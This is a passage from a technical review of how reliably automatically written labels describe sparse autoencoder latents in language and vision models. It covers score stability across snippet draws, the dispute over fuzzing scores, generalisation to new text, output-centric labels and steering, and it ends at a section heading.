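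$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\;s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs and $t_{0.025,4}$ allows for having estimated it from so few.

An average label score can be precise and still not be useful for comparing SAEs. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them repeatedly during training. The choice of variant explained 16 per cent of the variance in label scores, while changes from one snapshot to the next within a training run explained 72 per cent.

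The ranking of individual latents is much less stable than the average. On Pythia, average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, although the ICC was only 0.18. To see what happens at the top of the ranking, van der Ben and colleagues compare the $k$ best latents from two runs. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets and $N$ is the number of latents, the overlap and its approximate value under random selection are

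$$J_k=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad J_k^{\text{chance}}=\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

They report lift, which is the overlap between two lists of $k$ latents divided by the overlap expected by chance. With 250 latents and $k=10$, two lists that share five latents have an overlap of 5/15 and a lift of about 16. Identical lists have a lift of 49.

| Change ($k=10$) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
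|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Wording | 28 / 44 | 43 / 44 | 9 / 12 | 43 / 30 |

About nine of the ten latents with the best detection scores stay in the top ten after rewording, but on average fewer than one does after a new draw. The shifts in average scores don't affect this result, since lift uses only the order of latents within each run.

This is a serious problem for any filter that keeps the top-scoring latents. If the ICC is 0.18, a latent that scores 0.10 above average should score only about 0.02 above average on a new draw of snippets. Much of the filter's selection is therefore based on luck with the snippets. It will discard latents that are just as good as those it keeps, and the scores of the kept latents will be too high unless someone measures them again on fresh text.

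Fixed thresholds are similarly unreliable when tests are short. If a scorer guessed on 20 balanced snippets per label, about 58 out of 1,000 worthless labels would pass a threshold of 0.7 (14 right). With 200 snippets, practically none would.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of biomolecular structure, sets its threshold to guard against lucky guesses. It gives each latent between 24 and 54 intruder tests and requires an accuracy of 0.5, where guessing gives 0.2. Even with 24 tests, a latent with no pattern would pass at most about one time in 1,000. The threshold does not guard against a latent that behaves differently on other data.

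Averaging several draws should help as well. If their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $m$ draws is

$$\frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

Averaging ten draws would raise the ICC of detection scores from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. If a score's true ICC is zero, averaging can't raise it.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and being cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. The ICC threshold is sensible, but the lift threshold is too low for choosing individual latents, because with 250 latents, two top-ten lists can reach a lift of 2 while sharing fewer than one latent on average. Van der Ben and colleagues also ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

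### The disagreement about fuzzing

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score and fuzzing unreliable under every change. But Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing came closest to human ratings of labels, and Paulo and Belrose found that it tracked human performance on the intruder test better than detection did. Even in van der Ben and colleagues' results, fuzzing had the highest ICC and lift of the four scores under new draws. They judge it unreliable mainly because of its results under the other changes, especially rewording.

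Both findings about fuzzing can be right, but the fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' study were most likely more reliable than those with ICCs of 0.35 and 0.16. Random error in a score limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. With an ICC of 0.35, the expected correlation with even a perfect measure of label quality is at most √0.35, or 0.59, and with an ICC of 0.16 it is at most 0.40. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 with ratings that must have contained errors too, although chance could have raised it because they had only 81 labels.

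One likely reason for the low ICC under rewording is that the test is short. Paulo and colleagues score each label on 200 snippets. Van der Ben and colleagues use only 20 for detection, and the fuzzing scores in their printed examples are all 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60, which suggests a test of similar size. If so, one changed answer moves a latent's score by 0.05. The standard deviation of fuzzing scores within a draw was around 0.04, so a paraphrase needs to change only one or two answers to reorder the latents. The low ICC therefore doesn't show that fuzzing responds to wording instead of meaning.

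The scores also had little room to differ, because the average fuzzing scores in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments were between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues' scores had a median of 0.76 and varied more between latents, so the same amount of error would affect the ranking much less.

Several things could have kept the scores near chance. The fuzzing prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published lacks the worked examples that Paulo and colleagues give their scorer. Gemini Flash may have failed to recognise wrongly marked snippets, as EleutherAI's early scorer did. The latents may also have been harder to describe, because the BatchTopK SAEs have about 160 active latents per token, compared with fewer than 60 in the SAEs of Paulo and colleagues.

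The case against fuzzing is strong for short tests with a scorer that can barely do the task, but weak for the longer tests that agreed with people. A fairer test would score the same labels on two separate sets of 200 snippets, using a scorer that does clearly better than chance.

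## Whether labels hold on text they were not written from

New snippets from the same corpus can change a latent's score even when its label stays nearly the same. A different kind of text is a harder test. People use labels to search new corpora and to predict how a latent will behave on a new prompt, so a label has to describe that behavior beyond the examples the explainer was given.

### Two early warnings

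The apparent meaning of a unit can depend on the dataset searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an older language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that opened with a date and described an event, and in novels, to sentences about people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

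Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' top-example sets and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of the top-example sets for random directions in BERT's activation space. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that pattern.

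Bolukbasi and colleagues give two causes besides annotator error. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction come from a different part of the space for each dataset. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences in any one part tend to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

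SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so every dataset has ten sentences that activate it most, while a sparse latent may not activate on a dataset at all. But sparsity doesn't seem to remove the problem, because the same Pythia latent got a label about bacteria on general text and one about computer viruses on GitHub code.

Labels can also be too broad and still score well in simulation, such as "the word stop" for a latent that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". According to Gao and colleagues, this problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because the latents become sparser and more specific. A familiar-sounding label then covers more text on which the latent does not fire.

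Measuring the precision of English labels with GPT-4 was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used patterns of tokens that a program can check. The program takes up to 16 activating examples and cuts each one to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then finds which of the remaining tokens can be replaced by any other token. Gao and colleagues measured recall on another 16 activating examples. For one latent, whose examples are about pranks and puns, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 but a recall of only 0.56. For another, whose examples are mostly strings with numbers in them, precision and recall were both close to 0.05. Low values don't prove that a latent is unreadable, since token patterns can't express a meaning that many different words share.

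### New text that resembles the activating examples

A latent can also fail to fire on text that looks just like its activating examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu measure how often this happens. They prompt GPT-4.1 mini with 15 activating examples, with the active tokens marked, and have it write ten new texts that keep what the examples have in common and vary where the examples vary. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new texts on which it fires.

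Tian and colleagues give GPT-4.1 mini 15 examples but no label. When they added a label in early trials, the new texts it wrote were less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

The main test covered 2,061 of the million latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Most were highly sensitive, but sensitivity scores ranged from 0 to 1, and their correlation with automated label scores was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

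Eight latents with label scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero, meaning that none of the ten texts generated to test each one activated it. For three of them, Tian and colleagues suspect the test was at fault, because the new texts opened with the words that should have activated the latent. In about 30 per cent of all generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the target. Most of these texts still activated their latents, but they failed to do so more often than texts with longer openings. The other five latents may still activate on some texts like the ones they failed on. A latent that activates on a quarter of such texts would fail all ten tests about one time in 18.

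A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written poor imitations. To check, people compared single texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing each text's source. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, they rated 79 per cent as indistinguishable from the examples. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of 24 real activating texts. Poor imitation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. Some of these latents may have arbitrary exceptions of the kind absorption would produce, and others may depend on something in the context that people missed and the generated texts lacked. In both cases, a label written from the examples would lead readers to expect activations that don't occur.

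Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Tian and colleagues found a similar decline in seven SAE designs. At a given width, SAEs with more active latents per token tended to be more sensitive.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found almost the reverse with paraphrases. They trained small TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured the share of cases in which a latent that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. For the rarer latents, this share fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the limit $k$ on active latents rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary width made hardly any difference. Common latents were much more stable.

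This happens because only the $k$ strongest latents fire, so a small change in wording can push out a borderline latent even if its own score has barely moved. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 per cent of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6 per cent. No label can fully predict when one of these latents will fire, because that depends partly on how strong its competitors are.

The difference in SAE design doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree about the number of active latents, since Tian and colleagues also tested TopK SAEs. A more likely reason is the difference in text, because an imitation of the activating examples can reuse their key words, whereas a paraphrase replaces many of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may legitimately encode wording, and such a latent should stop activating when the wording changes. For example, a latent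 for words that begin with "sta" should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces "station" with "terminal".

### New text written from the label

FADE's clarity score tests a label using text that a model writes from it. Puri and colleagues take the comparison text from a corpus, because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. Clarity works best alongside responsiveness and purity, which use existing text, because the three scores together can indicate the kind of mismatch between label and latent.

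| Low scores | Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The label is not specific enough to produce activating text | "Belt", for a latent that responds to "under someone's belt" |
| Clarity and purity | The latent also fires on many unrelated words | A latent that responds strongly to "each" |
| Purity | The label gives the main concept, but the latent is polysemantic | A latent with several unrelated meanings |
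| Responsiveness and purity | The label is far too broad | A latent whose concept is one part of what the label covers |

The label "belt" probably did well on existing text because the snippets came from different levels of the latent's activation, so few of them were about ordinary belts. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents whose labels also had low clarity but moderate to high scores on the other two measures.

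They also compared two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, using the existing labels from Neuronpedia and new ones that they wrote themselves.

| Labels | Dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| New | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| New | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A clarity of 0.29 means that a text written from the label has only about a 65 per cent chance of activating the latent more strongly than an ordinary text does. Clarity fell more than the other scores in the larger dictionary. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words. The new labels were better at both sizes, so the labels cause at least part of the problem. But Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve their prompts,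 which gave their labels an advantage on these measures.

SAE latents were no easier to describe than neurons by this test. Neurons in the same model had an average clarity of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for latents in the smaller dictionary, although the latents had higher purity. When a latent represents a precise concept, text written from a nearly right label may not activate it at all.

The generated text also has to be of a kind that the latent can fire on. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) requires sentences of 15 to 30 words in natural, grammatically correct English. A latent for base64 might not fire on any such sentence, even if its label is accurate.

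Jiang and colleagues found more encouraging results with existing text. They kept labels based on chatbot conversations and tested how well the latents classified text properties in other datasets. For the Llama 70B SAE, the distribution of F1 scores was similar across three datasets with very different content, and they concluded that latents are "fairly robust to different domains". However, the distributions could be similar even if different latents did well on each dataset. In their other experiment, the labels that described organised and imaginative tones poorly were also based on chatbot conversations.

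### Confusing snippets and weaker examples

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan compared random negatives with snippets that activate only a similar latent. They used labels that a Qwen model and a Mistral model wrote for 100 random latents from each of eight models.

Each model's average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83 with random negatives, and between 0.64 and 0.71 with the harder ones. Averaged over the eight models, the harder negatives removed 39 per cent of the labels' advantage over guessing when Qwen wrote them and 30 per cent when Mistral did. Much of a typical label therefore applies to a group of similar latents, and a reader can't rely on it to pick out the right one.

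Labels were worse for the latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. In five of the eight models, the labels Qwen wrote for the 100 most important latents averaged between 0.47 and 0.57 even with random negatives, which is close to guessing. Mistral's averaged between 0.59 and 0.67. Many of these latents jointly rebuild a single dominant direction, which comes from a few extremely large activation values. Each training run does this with a different set of latents, so a label may have little to describe. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the averages rose to between 0.70 and 0.76.

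Labels can also fail on text that does activate the latent. In the forum experiment, labels written from the five strongest examples scored near chance on the next ten. About 40 per cent of the labels were closer, by embedding similarity, to the non-activating snippets than to the activating ones. The author suspected that the scoring methods, as well as the choice of examples, might be at fault. The experiment is a reason to test labels beyond the top examples, but it covered only 40 latents from one SAE, so it can't show how many labels fail in general.

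### Running a model on its labels

A strict test of labels is to replace the SAE's encoder with a language model that reads the labels and the text, predicts every latent's activation and passes the predictions to the decoder. If the labels described the latents completely, the model under study would behave as before. The test is strict because the labels have to be right about every latent at once, including the thousands that are inactive. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried it on one layer of Pythia-160M.

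Paulo and Belrose first replaced the layer's MLP with a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token. After labelling the latents with the usual pipeline, they had Llama 3 8B rate, from 0 to 9, how strongly the last token of a passage should activate each one. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

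Llama predicted strong activations far too often, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled its predictions separately for each latent:

$$\tilde a = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(\hat a)\big)$$

Here $\hat a$ is Llama's prediction and $\tilde a$ is that prediction after rescaling. $F_{\text{pred}}$ and $F_{\text{true}}$ give the share of predicted and true activations at or below a given value. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, only the highest 0.1% of the predictions for it stay above zero.

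The rewritten model did no better than one with the transcoder's entire output set to zero. Its next-token loss matched that of a Pythia model trained on 10 to 15 per cent of the data. The transcoder itself caused part of this damage, since even with its true activations the model matched a Pythia model trained on 25 per cent of the data. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. Without rescaling, the model was about as bad as one with hardly any training. Replacing only a random share of the latents was worse than setting the same share to zero.

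The main cause was false alarms. Llama rejected only about 80 per cent of the inactive latents, which left roughly 6,500 false alarms on each token, compared with 32 active latents. Even if it had rejected 99 per cent, there would have been more than 300 false alarms per token. Rescaling removes most of them, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero.

EleutherAI studied the errors separately in a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents, about 50 of which are active at a time. The table shows what share of the active latents different versions of the method identified.

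| Scorer and labels | Active latents identified |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, labels from the strongest examples | 34% |
| Llama 8B, labels from all deciles | 42% |
| Llama 70B, labels from all deciles | 44% |
| Llama 8B, labels from all deciles with their fuzzing scores | 58% |

A larger scorer helped much less than information about which labels to trust. The scorer rejected about 90 per cent of inactive latents, which still left about 13,000 false alarms. Keeping only predictions with more than 99.9 per cent confidence left about 170 latents, and these included a truly active one only 1 per cent of the time. Even when EleutherAI gave the scorer only active latents, its predictions of their strength correlated with the true values at between 0.16 and 0.21.

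The scorer identified strongly active latents more often than weakly active ones, and the strong ones affect the model's predictions most. Keeping only the strongest fifth of the active latents, with their true activations, changed those predictions by the same order of magnitude as using the whole SAE. In both experiments, labels with higher detection or fuzzing scores led to fewer errors, so these scores give some indication of how a label will perform on arbitrary text.

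Paulo and Belrose's test was also harsher than it needed to be. Llama 3 8B is a weak scorer by current standards, and its mistakes count against the labels. The rescaling was unreliable because an average latent is active on only about ten of the 10,000 passages. When Paulo and Belrose used the true distribution of activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than the one with zeros. They expect that 100,000 passages would give a similar improvement without the true distribution, but they could not afford to test this. For larger gains, they recommend more specific labels, which an explainer might write if it could compare examples from very similar latents.

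## Whether labels predict a latent's effect on the model's output

All the tests so far, including the attempt to run a model on its labels, concern when a latent fires. An active latent also affects the model's output, which matters to anyone who amplifies a latent to steer a model. A label written from activating examples may not describe this effect.

Paulo and colleagues found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words associated with reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of sentence, so its inputs have no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6. The latent's effect can be described in a few words, but to describe its inputs exactly, an explainer would have to work out when the model is likely to output such a word, which means approximating much of the model's computation up to that layer.

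### An early test on neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Jing Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It tested whether a neuron merely encodes a concept or the model also uses the neuron to handle that concept.

Explanations for 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 were tested to see whether each neuron fired on text that fitted its explanation, and only on such text. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores did not have more accurate explanations.

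For the second question, the researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They also ran it on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and inserted it into the first run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, usually on many neurons at once.

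Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answers about as often as random neurons did, though they did slightly better on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs did much better, so the explanations had missed useful neurons. But the researchers found no task in which a single neuron could change the answer, so part of the problem was that GPT-2 XL spreads each concept over hundreds of neurons. The result is a reason to test SAE labels in the same way, but it isn't evidence that they would fail.

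### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues designed a score for the effects of SAE latents. They take 30 prompts and cut each one off at the first token where the latent fires. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads each passage, followed by a sentence saying that it contains an amplified amount of something, and computes the probability that the label comes next. The score is

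$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the label, $x$ is a prompt, $G_I(x)$ is the model's continuations with the intervention, $G(x)$ is its continuations without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The score measures how much more probable the label becomes when the scorer reads the altered text instead of the normal text. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the label is typically about 2.7 times as probable. Every prompt activates the latent, so even the normal continuation may be on the latent's subject. Subtracting the second term limits the score to what the intervention adds.

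A strong enough intervention makes almost any latent look easy to describe, because the model ends up repeating a few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its altered ones:

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t p(t\mid x)\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p_I(t\mid x)}\right]$$

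where $p$ and $p_I$ are the probabilities of next token $t$ without and with the intervention. If the intervention changes nothing, $\sigma$ is 0. If it moves half of the probability to a word the model would never have chosen, $\sigma$ is ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding the same amount of every latent would not be a fair alternative, since an amount that barely affects the output for one latent can overwhelm it for another. For each latent, the researchers search for the amount that brings $\sigma$ to within 10 per cent of the target.

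For this test, the explainer generates labels from the intervention's effects instead of from activating text. The explainer receives ten other prompts, each with a list of the tokens that the intervention made more probable. At layer 32, these labels scored higher than shuffled labels.

Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that the usual pipeline would discard as unreadable have effects that are easy to describe. The two scores belong to different labels, one written from activating examples and the other from changes in the output, so the result doesn't show that ordinary labels with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects. The correlation nearly disappeared in the last layer and in the early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout.

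### Labels from promoted tokens

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues directly tested how well ordinary labels, which are based on activating examples, describe a latent's effect on the model's output. They compared these with two kinds of output-centric label. VocabProj uses the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes or suppresses most. TokenChange amplifies the latent on 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most on average. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

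In the output test, a judge model is given three sets of text, one generated with the latent amplified and two with other latents amplified, and picks the set that matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the input test, a model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the latent's average activation is higher on the sentences that fit. It fails if the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences, so pass rates can be far below 50 per cent. The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first, for three groups of SAEs.

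| Evidence for the label | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | GPT-2, residual stream | GPT-2, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| All three, one label | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |
| All three labels joined | 39.1 / 55.5 | 42.4 / 46.9 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

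Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that activating examples are better for predicting inputs and output-centric methods are better for predicting outputs. The table clearly supports the first conclusion but is less clear on the second, because output-centric labels score between 1 point lower and 4 points higher than labels from activating examples on the output test, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points. The difference was larger for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, where labels from activating examples scored 49.2 per cent, VocabProj 56.5 and TokenChange 54.9. The judge may also favour output-centric labels slightly, because it is instructed to look for words that appear in the label.

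None of these labels predicts effects well. If a judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right set, a score of 56.5 per cent means it recognises the set about 35 per cent of the time. For the ordinary labels on Gemma, the figure is about 24 per cent. So a label written from activating examples carries some information about the output, and an output-centric label carries only somewhat more.

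Combining the evidence brings a larger gain, mostly on the input test. Giving the explainer the activating examples and both token lists raised the input score by 6 to 16 points over activating examples alone. Promoted tokens probably help because many latents promote words related to what they fire on, which helps the explainer tell which of several shared properties matters. The tokens are therefore worth including even if the label only needs to describe when a latent fires. They also take little computation to obtain. For the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj and TokenChange needed about 140 and 390 times less computation than activating examples. Joining the three finished labels gave the best output score on Llama but lowered the input score.

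Sometimes the text a latent fires on and the words it promotes are informative only together. One latent fires on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, a combination that suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also read 100 pairs of labels that had passed both tests. The VocabProj label matched the ordinary one in 41 pairs, was more general in 23, and described a different but complementary aspect of the latent in another 23. In the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear relation.

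Output-centric labels can also help find inputs that activate latents that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents with no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, built from the labels and token lists. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream latents but only 9 per cent of the MLP ones. Most of the activated latents responded to a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one listed token. These latents are not dead, but one activation in about 1,600 attempts is weak evidence that the label is right.

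Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may fail on latents that are not naturally expressed in words, such as the dense latents that track a token's position.

### An agent that describes both ends

DAFI, an agent that Liu and colleagues built in 2026, describes a latent's inputs, its effect on the output, and the connection between them. It starts from activating examples on Neuronpedia or from its own search through single tokens. It then amplifies the latent in texts that activate it and checks which output tokens change. It revises whichever description scores badly, for up to ten rounds.

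Each description has its own score. For the input description, a model writes prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, and both rates must reach 0.8 to pass. For the output description, a judge picks out the tokens that fit it. The score is the share of the total increase that falls on those tokens, minus a penalty for any of them that the latent suppresses, and the pass mark is 0.5. Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1. The description "affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6. "Adjectives" also fits "fierce", so it scores 4/6. A judge rates the connection from 1 to 5, with 4 needed to pass, and these ratings agreed well with those of two human researchers.

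On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's input score was 91 per cent, compared with 78 for SAGE, an earlier agent that describes only inputs. Its output score was 67 per cent, compared with 28 for TokenChange. The output gap overstates the improvement, because DAFI revises its descriptions using the same scores reported here, while TokenChange gets one attempt. A fairer comparison is with Claude Code, a general-purpose agent that Liu and colleagues gave the same pass marks and up to ten rounds. On 25 latents, with no budget limit, Claude Code scored 94 per cent for inputs and 55 for outputs, but used about 18 times as many tokens per latent as DAFI.

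DAFI's descriptions give another estimate of how often a latent's inputs match its effects. Among 215 latents whose input and output descriptions both passed, Liu and colleagues found that the two expressed the same concept for only 29 per cent. For 64 per cent they found different but related concepts, which they call a shift, and for the other 7 per cent they found no connection.

A shift doesn't always make an ordinary label misleading. Someone who knew only the input label could probably guess that a latent that fires on "tourism" promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, or that one that fires on trucks promotes "freight" and "loading". It would be much harder to guess that a latent for "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", or that one for "progress" promotes British forms such as "whilst". The 7 per cent may also be too low, because a language model can find a plausible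 link between many pairs of concepts. Pairing input descriptions with the output descriptions of other latents would show how often the judge accepts a link that isn't there.

### Labelling by steering a vision model

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) labels latents in two models that read images, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. Each model has a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model that reads them. The researchers give the encoder a blank white image, add one latent's direction at every position in a middle layer, and get a label by prompting the language model to describe the image. As with the verbalizers described earlier, the label comes from the latent's direction alone, without activating examples.

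Their tests measure whether such a label predicts what activates the latent, the reverse of what was tested in text models. In one test, an image generator draws pictures from the label, and the AUROC measures how well the latent's activation separates these pictures from random photographs. For Gemma 3, labels from the blank image scored 0.68, and labels from the five most activating images, with the active regions highlighted, scored 0.79. Amplifying the latent while showing those five images raised the score to 0.84. Combining both kinds of evidence therefore worked best in vision models too.

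Steering can also correct a bias in labels from activating images. For one latent, these images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. The latent responded to the branches, but the top images often included birds. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 latents where the two methods' scores differed most. In 125 of them, the label from the highlighted images described an animal, while the label from steering described the background. Because these latents were selected for their large score differences, they don't show how common the bias is. But labels from top images scored better on most measures when they resembled the label from steering, so a mismatch between the two is a useful sign that a label needs checking.

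### A wrong label or a different question

A label can correctly describe the inputs that activate a latent without predicting the latent's effect on the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "the word 'primary'" is accurate, but it would mislead someone choosing a latent for steering. By contrast, a latent in layer 22 promotes different tokens from the ones that activate it, but at the right strength it makes the model write coherent sentences about hair.

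Arad and colleagues use two scores to separate the two kinds of latent. The input score is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures how probable those promoted tokens become when they amplify the latent after the words "In my experience,". Latents rarely scored high on both. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third, while latents in between tended to score low on both. A latent can have a low input score even if its inputs are easy to describe, because the score only counts matches with promoted tokens.

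The intervention can also cause a mismatch between a latent's label and its effect. It may be too weak or too strong, or the latent may have a clear effect only in certain contexts, which is why DAFI amplifies latents in text that activates them. The concept may be split across several latents, so amplifying one does little. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents whose activations best track a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and suggests also including split latents.

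Before rejecting a label, it makes sense to test whether it predicts both the inputs that activate the latent and the latent's effect on the model's output. If it predicts the inputs well but the effect badly, it describes what activates the latent, while the user wants to know what the latent does. If it predicts both badly, either the label is wrong or the latent has no clear meaning.

When latents are used to search or compare collections of text, only the inputs that activate them matter, so an output-centric label could mislead. For example, a count of documents that activate the reputation latent would include many where a word about reputation was likely but never appeared.

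Choosing latents for steering requires knowing how they affect the output, and the best evidence comes from amplifying each latent and observing what changes. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues dropped latents with output scores below 0.1. The average steering score for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's own, lower results for SAEs. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07. The filter also may not work everywhere. In a test by Liu and colleagues on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, choosing latents with DAFI's descriptions did 23 per cent better than using no filter and 31 per cent better than filtering by output score, which implies that the output-score filter was slightly worse than no filter.

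Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires describing both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the output, because the explanation has to connect the prompt to the output. Even if both descriptions are accurate, one would also have to remove the latent from that run and see whether the answer changes, because amplifying a latent only shows what it can do at an artificially high activation.

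## How labels have performed in data analysis and model studies

Researchers also use labels for tasks such as comparing datasets, searching for texts and explaining a model's answer. When they succeed, that is some evidence that the labels are reliable, but the evidence is weak if they could have succeeded with bad labels, for instance because someone checked every result against the text.

### Recovering known differences between datasets

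Jiang and colleagues tested their Llama 3.3 70B SAE on differences they already knew. In one test they compared the chatbot tones described earlier, and in the other they compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres. For each tone or genre, they took the five latents whose frequency rose most, and GPT-5 compared their existing labels with the name of the tone or genre. A match scored 1, a related label 0.5 and an unrelated label 0.

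The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both sets of texts and described the main difference in a sentence. This worked better for genres (0.90) and about equally well for tones (0.78).

The scoring was lenient. GPT-5 was instructed to use the closest match when there were several items, so the SAE apparently had five chances to match while the baseline had one sentence. One worked example in the prompt counts archaic and poetic diction as "related" to the Korean language.

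In at least one case, though, the score seems too low. The label for the organised tone, about transition points between questions and answers, scored only 0.5. But the printed instruction for that tone was to write answers as a FAQ, so much of the label describes what changed.

### Safeguards when nobody knows the answer

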